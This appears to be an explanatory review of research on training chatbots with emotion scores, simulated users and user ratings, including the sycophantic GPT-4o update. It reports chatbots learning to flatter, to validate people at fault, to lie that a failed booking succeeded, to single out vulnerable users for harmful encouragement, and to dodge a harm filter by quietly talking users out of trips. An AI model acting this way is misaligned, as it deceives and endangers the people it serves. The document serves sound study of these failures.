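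The last and most cautious rule lets the AI act only if no self the person could become would have preferred it to do nothing. It works well in the hospital example, because the woman as she is prefers the better life, and the altered woman would be content either way. But if she could also become an ascetic who thinks comfort is bad for the soul, that possible self's objection would rule out the treatment. In Bob's case, the rule requires the AI to do nothing.

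Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI knew exactly what a person wanted at each point in time and how people change, so better measurement would not remove these problems. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

### Which changes may an AI cause?

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems harmful or influence that seems good. Bob's −100 and +100 could also belong to a man who dreads exercise and then comes to love it, and many people would want the AI to encourage him. The difference must lie in something the scores leave out, such as why the person changed, whether his beliefs became more accurate, and whether he could have refused.

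Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn considerations like these into limits. They argue that any AI people use regularly will influence what they want, so the aim should be to govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The machine may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

1. It must not set her immediate wants, goals, commitments and deeper values too far against one another.
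2. Looking back at the end, she must largely endorse what happened.
3. Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone otherwise.
4. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape what she wants.
5. The less sure it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The woman whose brain the machine altered would pass several of these tests. Her wants may be perfectly consistent, she endorses the result, and she needn't believe anything false. The fifth test would stop the surgery only if the machine was unsure of her wishes, so preventing it depends mostly on the third, which Kanwal and Tran write as a budget. At each step they measure the distance between her expected preferences with the AI and without it, and they require the sum of these distances to stay below a limit, B.

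A small lasting change can add more to this sum than a large brief one. Suppose B is 100, and a tutoring program makes a girl like mathematics 2 points more, permanently. That uses up the budget in 50 weeks, while a campaign that moves a voter by 20 points for the four weeks before an election uses only 80. Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance at any one time, which would rule out the campaign if engineers set it below 20, but good teaching would still use up the budget. They suggest comparing a tutoring AI with a human tutor instead of with no tutor, which would help. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for addiction or violence, where leaving someone's preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. Their paper offers a framework, with no experiments and no values for the limits.

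Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a test closer to ordinary judgment. They say a conversation disempowers someone if it moves her towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. In their example, a woman deciding whether to support clearing a forest understands the facts, but an AI subtly pressures her into thinking economic needs should come first. They would object equally if it pushed her the other way, because they think people have to discover their own values. They don't see deferring to someone, or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, as a problem in itself.

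It is hard to tell an authentic change from an inauthentic one, and the person herself may not know. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that secretly aimed to shift their judgments. When it argued for leniency, the average rating of how immoral an act was fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway, but the researchers say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. By contrast, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that users' priorities shifted towards personal concerns only temporarily. If a short conversation can change a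 moral judgment without the person noticing, altering people is much easier than brain surgery, and asking them whether anyone has influenced them is a poor safeguard.

Outside tests can catch some cases. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) checks whether an assistant giving advice tries to override values that most people would find odd. A simulated user might care a great deal about palindromes and have to choose between satisfying that preference and making more money. But detecting a slow shift in a user's values over months of conversation would need a different test.

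Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with a case that an assistant could face now. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. None of the eight rules settles what the assistant should do, but it matters what caused her to change her mind. If her doctor has told her that she has recovered, the assistant should place the order. If the assistant has spent a month soothing her worries because that raised her satisfaction, her new request is partly a product of its training, and it should at least remind her what she first asked for and why.

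## What happens when AI is trained on smiles or simulated emotion?

Researchers have already rewarded AI systems for signs of human happiness, though none of those systems could operate on anyone's brain. The early experiments used cameras to observe real people. Since 2025, several groups have instead used a language model that plays a person in conversation and scores how that person feels.

### Learning from real faces

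In 2016 Goren Gordon and colleagues described a robot that helped preschool children learn words in a second language. Each child played a word game with the robot on a tablet while software estimated from the child's face how positive and how engaged the child was. The robot's reward combined the two estimates, and over several sessions it learned which kinds of encouragement suited each child. The study followed 34 children for two months. The children learned new words, but the advantage that Gordon and colleagues reported for the adaptive robot was that children who used it came to show more positive expressions than those whose robot didn't adapt.

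In *Learning via Social Awareness*, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2018) started with a program trained to make simple line drawings. They recorded the faces of a small group of people looking at its drawings, trained a model to predict which drawings would get a positive expression, and adjusted the program to favour those drawings. New viewers rated the adjusted program's drawings more highly than the original's and looked more pleased by them. This resembles the part of Hibbard's plan in which a machine learns to predict happiness and then uses the predictions as values.

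Yuchen Cui and colleagues (2020) used faces differently in *The EMPATHIC Framework*. People watched a simulated taxi drive around in a simple game, and their pay depended on how well it did. A neural network learned to tell from their reactions whether the taxi was doing well, and the researchers then used live reactions to improve its driving. Here a smile is evidence about the task, as the patient's words are for Russell's robot, so a machine that can tell genuine smiles from forced ones gains nothing by forcing people to smile.

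None of the systems in these experiments did anything drastic because their possible actions were so limited. The tutor could choose among a few remarks and gestures, the drawing program could only draw, and the taxi could only drive, so they could score only by pleasing the viewer in the intended way. Yudkowsky also expected weak machines to behave well, so these results don't contradict him. They do show that facial expressions, though unreliable, carry enough information for a machine to learn from.

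### A language model that plays the user

A chatbot has far more options, since it can say anything. In *RLVER*, work done at the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on something close to Hibbard's reward. They instructed it to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them.

The friend was a second language model. For each conversation, the researchers gave it a personality, a detailed background story and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen. After every reply from the chatbot, the second model reasoned about how the reply would make this person feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the person's next message. Conversations lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the score fell to zero. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

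Wang and colleagues wrote 500 of these scenarios for training and 100 for testing, covering eight kinds of wish. They tried two reinforcement learning algorithms, each with and without a step in which the chatbot reasons privately before it answers. The table compares the best combination, which used the reasoning step, with the untrained model and two much larger commercial systems. A dialogue counts as failed if the emotion score ends below 10.

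| Model | Emotional support: score | Emotional support: failed | Ordinary chat: score | Ordinary chat: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 14% | 83.0 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 | 11% |

The trained model gained 66 points at emotional support but only 24 in ordinary chat, where it remained far behind both commercial systems. The training did little damage to its other skills. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its instruction-following score from 70.4 to 68.6, while its programming score rose slightly.

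### Is the emotion score safe to maximise?

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The term "verifiable" comes from mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check a model's answer. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward is harder to hack than an ordinary reward model because the simulator writes out the thoughts that justify each change in the score, and anyone can inspect them. They also argue that the chatbot can't exploit a single preference because the simulated users want different things. They checked whether the chatbot was earning points merely by writing more, a common form of reward hacking. The best model's replies were at first shorter than those of the version without the reasoning step, and grew longer only after its scores had risen.

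An explanation makes a simulated emotion score easier to inspect, but doesn't make it correct. The score is one language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel, whereas the answer to a sum doesn't depend on who checks it. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conversation of this kind inherently non-verifiable, because there is no single right reply to compare with. The model simulating the person is itself trained, so it can make the same mistakes as the reward models it was meant to improve on. Checking the length of replies rules out only one way of gaming the score.

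The researchers also tracked how the chatbot earned its points. Praise became much more common over training, and so did "deep empathy", which rose more than eightfold in the best model. Advice and analysis of the person's problem stayed rare, though the best model's advice was better received than before. Wang and colleagues read this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. But half of the 500 training scenarios involve someone who wants help with self-reflection, an analysis of what went wrong or of other people's motives, or practical advice. If praise and sympathy raise the scores of people who came for something else, the simulated users are easier to please than real ones.

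Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator that never revealed its hidden wish and gave credit only to replies that addressed it. They describe the standard simulator as more receptive, because general encouragement can please it even when the chatbot has missed the point. When they showed both simulators the same replies, the standard one responded with a better mood 52% of the time and the strict one 33%.

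Training with the strict simulator worked badly. The model with the reasoning step scored 66.4 on the usual test instead of 79.2, and the model without it scored only 19.8. The researchers suggest that a strict simulator gives a weak model too few successes to learn from. When they tested the original models on the strict simulator, the best one's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Some of that fall reflects a harder test, and there is no figure for the untrained model's score on it, so it is hard to say how much of the original gain was skill at pleasing one particular simulator.

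The main results can't settle this either, because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, was the default simulator in both training and testing. If the chatbot learned to exploit a quirk of DeepSeek-V3, that would have raised the chatbot's test score too. DeepSeek-V3 also sorted the chatbot's replies into praise, empathy and advice.

### Other simulators, and real people

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a better check in *EIBench*, because they tested their models on a simulator that was not used in training. They wrote 2,222 scenarios of four kinds. In *support* scenes the user is distressed, in *repair* scenes the chatbot must regain trust after a mistake, in *charm* scenes it must start a friendly conversation, and in *defence* scenes the user pushes for something it should refuse.

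The simulator tracks two numbers, how upset the user is and how much the user trusts the chatbot. Each scenario sets a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a breakdown for both. The start scores 0, the good outcome +1 and the breakdown −1, and the scenario's score is the average of the two results. Suppose a user's anger starts at 75, a good outcome is 50 and a breakdown is 95. Ending at 60 scores (75 − 60)/(75 − 50) = 0.6. Ending at 85 scores −(85 − 75)/(95 − 75) = −0.5. A chatbot can score +1 without making an angry person blissful, which improves on a reward that always rises with mood.

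Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models and multiplied the scores by 100. Most did well at support, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with +56.5. All 15 scored below zero on defence, meaning the simulated users ended up angrier or less trusting than they began. Some models refused stiffly, and others wrote long, polite replies that avoided the user's complaint.

Then the researchers trained two Qwen models on the scenarios, with Qwen3-Max as the simulator. They rewarded the final outcome and also gave each reply credit according to whether it improved the user's state more than the other replies in the same conversation. Without that extra credit, the smaller model's average score stayed negative.

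| Model | Training simulator: before and after | Unfamiliar simulator: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 → +22.4 | −23.7 → +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 → +28.7 | +5.8 → +18.9 |

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of the simulator used in training, the smaller model kept nine tenths of its gain, while the larger one kept only about half. The smaller model's scores dropped most in the support and charm scenes, which depend on how warm a reply feels. So the models learned something general about handling people, along with something about what scored well with the training simulator.

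Comparing the two projects suggests that the simulated user's taste can matter a great deal. On the emotional-support benchmark where Tencent's model rose from 13.3 to 79.2, the smaller EIBench model rose from 16.3 to 28.7. DeepSeek-V3 played the users on that benchmark for both projects, but only Tencent had trained its model with DeepSeek-V3 as the user. Other differences could explain some of the gap, because the two groups used different starting models and training methods, and only about a quarter of the EIBench training scenes involved support.

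Each simulator also ranked its own model higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max ranked itself third of the 15, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked it eleventh. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked itself second, while Qwen3-Max ranked it tenth. With those self-ratings removed, the two simulators' rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.93).

Zhu and colleagues then collected more than 4,000 judgements from people who talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose the better one. The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so the simulators are a reasonable guide to which ordinary models people like. However, people ranked two Gemini models first and second, well above where either simulator had placed them, apparently because those models tended to talk as if they and the user were tackling the problem together. People compared only the 15 existing models, not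 the two that the researchers had trained. Those two would have been the most important to test, because training is what might break the link between the simulators' rankings and people's.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Tencent's model on simulated users who gaslight the chatbot, escalate arguments or demand unconditional validation. In 480 dialogues, the users' final mood averaged 0.963 out of 1 with the best trained model and 0.761 with the untrained model, and none of the trained model's conversations collapsed. In a separate test of how accurately it tracked what the user was feeling, the trained model was not measurably better. The mood scores are a good result for a companion chatbot under pressure, but they can't show whether it should have agreed with a demanding user.

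### Telling people they did nothing wrong

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the chatbot agreed too easily. Of the 500 people in Tencent's training scenarios, 66 secretly want to hear that they were not at fault and 57 want praise for what they did, together 24.6% of the pool. The chatbot never sees these wishes, so it could either try to guess who wants validation or become more willing to take everyone's side.

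Zhang and colleagues retrained the same base model in Tencent's environment, with a newer Qwen model playing the users. They varied only the share of validation-seekers (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). They showed each trained chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged 500 of the writers to be at fault and 500 not. Two language models from different companies labelled whether each reply told the writer they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two human annotators who didn't know the hypothesis also labelled 150 of the replies. The annotators agreed on 132 of these, and each language model matched at least 96% of those shared labels.

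Before training, the chatbot sided with 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without any validation-seekers did not change that figure. The figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the pool.

The chatbot was taking more people's side, but it had not lost its ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to distinguish how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of innocent writers the chatbot sides with, F the share of guilty ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

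discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means that the chatbot says "you did nothing wrong" more readily to everyone. At first, it sided with 61% of the innocent writers (H) and 34% of the guilty (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by an average of 0.46 and raised d′ by about 0.1. By the formulas, the chatbot would then side with about 79% of the innocent writers and tell about half of the guilty that they did nothing wrong, though the gap between the groups would remain.

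Asking for honesty hardly helped. Some posts ended with a request to be told directly if the writer was in the wrong. Across the training runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the chatbot's endorsement of guilty writers rose by 11 points when they made this request and by 13 points when they did not, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, in the training conversations, the rate at which the chatbot sided with simulated users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, even though these users should have had little use for blanket reassurance. The chatbot seldom challenged anyone, so there were few challenges for the reward to reinforce.

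Zhang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The effect remained when they compared models that had moved equally far from the starting model. It was a little weaker but still present when they replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation by a model that was not given the user's wish. That rating depended partly on how the user reacted, so the wish could still influence it.

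When the researchers told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and with other users less often than before. Williams and colleagues had found similar targeting in chatbots trained on simulated ratings. Neither version of the training made the chatbot's verdicts follow the facts more closely.

A developer who relied on standard tests would have released the model without noticing the change. On a benchmark of emotional intelligence, the trained models scored between 48 and 58, compared with 50.3 for the original, and their scores did not track the share of validation-seekers. The Qwen models' sycophancy scores moved by no more than about 4 points.

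Tencent's published models also showed the effect, but less strongly. When guilty writers asked for honesty, one of these models sided with them 3 to 6 percentage points more often than its base model did. Zhang and colleagues tested six usable empathy-trained models from several developers. Five of them sided with these writers more often than their base models did, according to both judges, and in one the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their base models in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. That experiment mainly covers one small model and one family of simulators, and nobody has yet run it with real users.

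The score was accurate about people's mood, since those who want to hear that they were right do feel better when they hear it. But it didn't measure whether the answer was true, and the chatbot had no way to limit the false comfort to the people who wanted it. This differs from the kind of failure Yudkowsky predicted, because the simulator didn't treat gibberish as happiness and the chatbot didn't seize control of its own score.

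### Does empathy cost accuracy?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found a different drawback. They trained the same Qwen model with another language model as the judge. The judge scored how well the chatbot understood the user's situation, how warmly it wrote, and whether its reply met the user's unspoken need. The reward used the harmonic mean of the three scores, which one low score pulls down more than it does an ordinary average. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so warmth couldn't easily make up for a low score on the other two measures. Smaller terms in the reward discouraged long replies and favored ones that seemed clear and accurate, but the judge didn't check facts.

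Counselling quality rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The share of trivia questions answered correctly fell from 35% to 29%, and the share of honest answers on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs fell from 26% to 20%. The model still told users what they wanted to hear on a test where it had almost always done so before. These results come from a single training run, and the honesty test has only 125 questions, so the fall amounts to seven or eight answers.

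Shi and colleagues don't blame warmth for most such losses. When they trained models by example instead, ordinary conversations with no added warmth often reduced the models' abilities as much as warm versions of the same conversations did. One model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% after training on the neutral version and to 59% after training on the warm one. This is good reason to suspect that retraining itself causes much of the loss. The reinforcement learning run had no neutral counterpart, so we can't tell how much of its loss came from the empathy reward.

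### Changing what earns the reward

A reward based on mood has another weakness, which is that some people are cheerful whatever a chatbot tells them. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, dealt with this by rewarding a reply only for doing better than its alternatives. Their system helps users complete practical tasks and looks up what they need in a database. At each turn it writes several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The reward for a reply is:

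(its score − the average score) / the standard deviation of the scores

If four replies score +1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the user would be satisfied whichever reply they got, the system learns nothing from that turn. This makes it harder for the system to gain reward from a user's good mood, but a flattering reply can still score higher than an honest one.

Feng and colleagues therefore add a separate reward at the end of the conversation for completing the task. They report that task success and users' sentiment both improved overall, while the effect on how accurately the system conveyed information was mixed. In conversations with people, the differences appeared mostly when the system was clearing up misunderstandings or closing a conversation. Task completion is easiest to define when the user wants something specific, such as a booking, and harder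 to define when they want to know whether they treated their sister badly.

Other developers have added rewards that push chatbots further towards pleasing people. *Echo-N1* (2025) rewards its companion chatbot for empathy and for a captivating, human-like style, so a chatbot that people find hard to leave could score well.

EIBench's defence scenes come closer to testing whether a chatbot can hold firm, and training on them raised the smaller model's score from −21.4 to +0.2. But the formula counts only the user's anger and trust, so a chatbot that gave in could score the same as one that politely refused, depending on how the simulated user reacted.

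Zhang and colleagues tried penalising their chatbot for siding with users who wanted to reflect on what they had done. The penalty made it less indulgent in one training run and more indulgent in another. A version of the penalty that depended on whether the user was at fault removed the problem in one run, reduced it in a second and failed in a third. They suggest auditing the mix of simulated users or adding some who reward being challenged. Both are easy because developers decide what simulated users want.

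## What happens when chatbots are trained on user satisfaction?

Training a chatbot on customers' ratings teaches it to give the answers those customers rate highly. The ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from the people who asked the questions. But people can give a thumbs-up to an answer that is false or that will harm them later.

### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how training on user feedback changes a model that starts out well behaved. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using them as good and bad examples. The updated model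 talked to more simulated users, and they repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses single answers marked good or bad. The usual methods need comparisons between two answers to the same question, which chatbot users seldom provide.

The researchers built four settings and generated 128,000 opening situations for them.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
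|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking a drug | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking software then fails to buy | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
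| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

The booking result doesn't depend on any weakness in the user, who can't see the software's error message. Users who hear about the error tend to give a bad rating, while users who hear that the flight is booked are sincerely pleased and give a good one, even though they have no ticket.

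### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement. That is unrealistic, since many people struggling with an addiction would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the users sensible and left a minority who could be won over by harmful means. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else good advice.

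The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) describes one of these conversations. Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, asks whether to take methamphetamine to stay alert at work, and the chatbot answers that it is "absolutely clear you need a small hit of meth". The chatbot gives this advice only when its stored notes describe Pedro as dependent on its guidance.

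A small incentive can be enough for a chatbot to learn to single out vulnerable users. Suppose that these users make up 2% of the total and rate encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 0.96. One that identifies the vulnerable users perfectly and encourages only them gets 1, a gain of 0.04 points per conversation.

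When the chatbot is unsure about a user, encouragement raises its expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Other users outnumber vulnerable ones 49 to 1, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users to make that likely. The simulated users gave clues that strong because the researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds, although the effect persisted when they left out the direct statement that a user was gullible. Real people give weaker clues, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversation can combine many of them.

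Zhang and colleagues' chatbot had no such clues and became more indulgent towards everyone. That is easier to detect than a chatbot indulging only some users. Carroll told The Washington Post that if a chatbot harmed only a small fraction of its users, nobody outside the company could detect it.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of good and bad answers. Even at up to 75% of the training data, this material did little to stop the harmful encouragement in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

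The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour because general tests don't contain the cues that trigger it. Models that had learned the behaviour often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference.

The other remedy was to have a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers gave it a plain instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the harmful conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. A traveller will eventually discover that she has no ticket,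 but she may never realise that the chatbot talked her out of going.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned the harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

When the researchers let the trained therapist chatbot reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and its reasoning showed few signs of ill intent. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so it can't settle whether the chatbot was trying to manipulate anyone.

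All these results depend on simulated users whom the researchers told to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training does when there are such users, but not how common they are or how strongly real people would reward the same replies. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its users enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used real evaluators and found that training on human approval made models better at misleading people about factual and programming questions. Those evaluators were harder to exploit individually than ordinary users, since a model usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator.

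### The GPT-4o update

The closest thing to this experiment with real people is OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

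An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the flattering answer gets the higher reward once the user score has more than 37.5% of the weight, and training would then push towards flattery instead of honesty. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

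OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The update also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details missing from OpenAI's account. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Among those, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for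 ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. Staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

User approval therefore influenced the result twice, once as a reward during training and again when OpenAI chose among the finished versions. Choosing the best of several versions is also optimisation, much like the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied.

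The new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can't explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March that predated the signal, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including the March version. But OpenAI had already used ratings in other ways.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reports like these can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI's own analysis in autumn 2025 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which is equivalent to 560,000 people but too small a share to change the average result of an A/B test.

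### What people like and what it does to them

Several studies have measured both how people rate a chatbot and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

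Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how people who talked to the endorsing chatbot differed from the others.

| Measure | People with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
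| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Intention to use it again for such questions | 13% higher |

The effects on people's judgement were larger in the two experiments that used invented quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing advice. A warm, human tone did not significantly change how much the advice swayed people. People trusted the advice more when they were told a human had written it, but it did not sway them more.

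Training on these ratings would push a company's chatbot towards endorsing users. The experiments are less clear about how much damage the endorsement does, because they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The experiments also recorded only what participants said they intended to do.

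Ratings from real users are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude and found that, across different subjects, users gave favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them. But each rating covers a whole conversation, so someone may have pressed thumbs-up because other parts of it were useful. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better conversation.

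*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and told some of them to discuss personal topics. People spent longest with the engaging voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but these advantages faded among heavy users.

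On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end of the trial but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not assign how long anyone talked to the chatbot, so growing loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. Either way, a company that treated time spent as a sign of satisfaction would count these people among its most satisfied users.

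*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points. That benefit shrank by about 0.12 points per session, while people's attachment persisted, and a month of use did not improve their longer-term wellbeing. A rating given in the first session would have reflected the better mood but not these later results.

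The worst cases are much rarer. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can't show how common such cases are. It also can't show whether the affection kept people talking. A company that used conversation length to measure engagement would still have seen these long conversations as a sign of success.

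### What companies say they now aim for

Soon after the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* said that OpenAI would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few days later, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. In training GPT-5, which came out that August, OpenAI scored answers from realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal.

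OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company then worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model responds to people in distress. It reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI's regular safety checks before release now also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI calls its commercial aim "healthy engagement", and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it looks at whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had added a measure of harm, but daily return, which had counted in HH's favour, was still a target. Google told The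 Washington Post that it wanted to make its chatbot engaging by making it useful, not by enhancing its personality.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to go further and offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Its reward would depend on later results, such as whether people regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. This answers much of the worry about paternalism, because the user has asked for the criticism.

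Training on results is difficult because they arrive weeks later and depend on much besides the conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, which Hibbard hoped to solve with better simulations. Training tends to follow plentiful signals, such as ratings.

### A test of how chatbots treat people

Several groups have built tests for the harms that ratings miss. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up a design code with three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, should not crowd out people's relationships with one another, and should not prolong conversations beyond what the user needs. They tested nine specific requirements, including rules against flattery, invented personal experiences and tricks to keep people talking.

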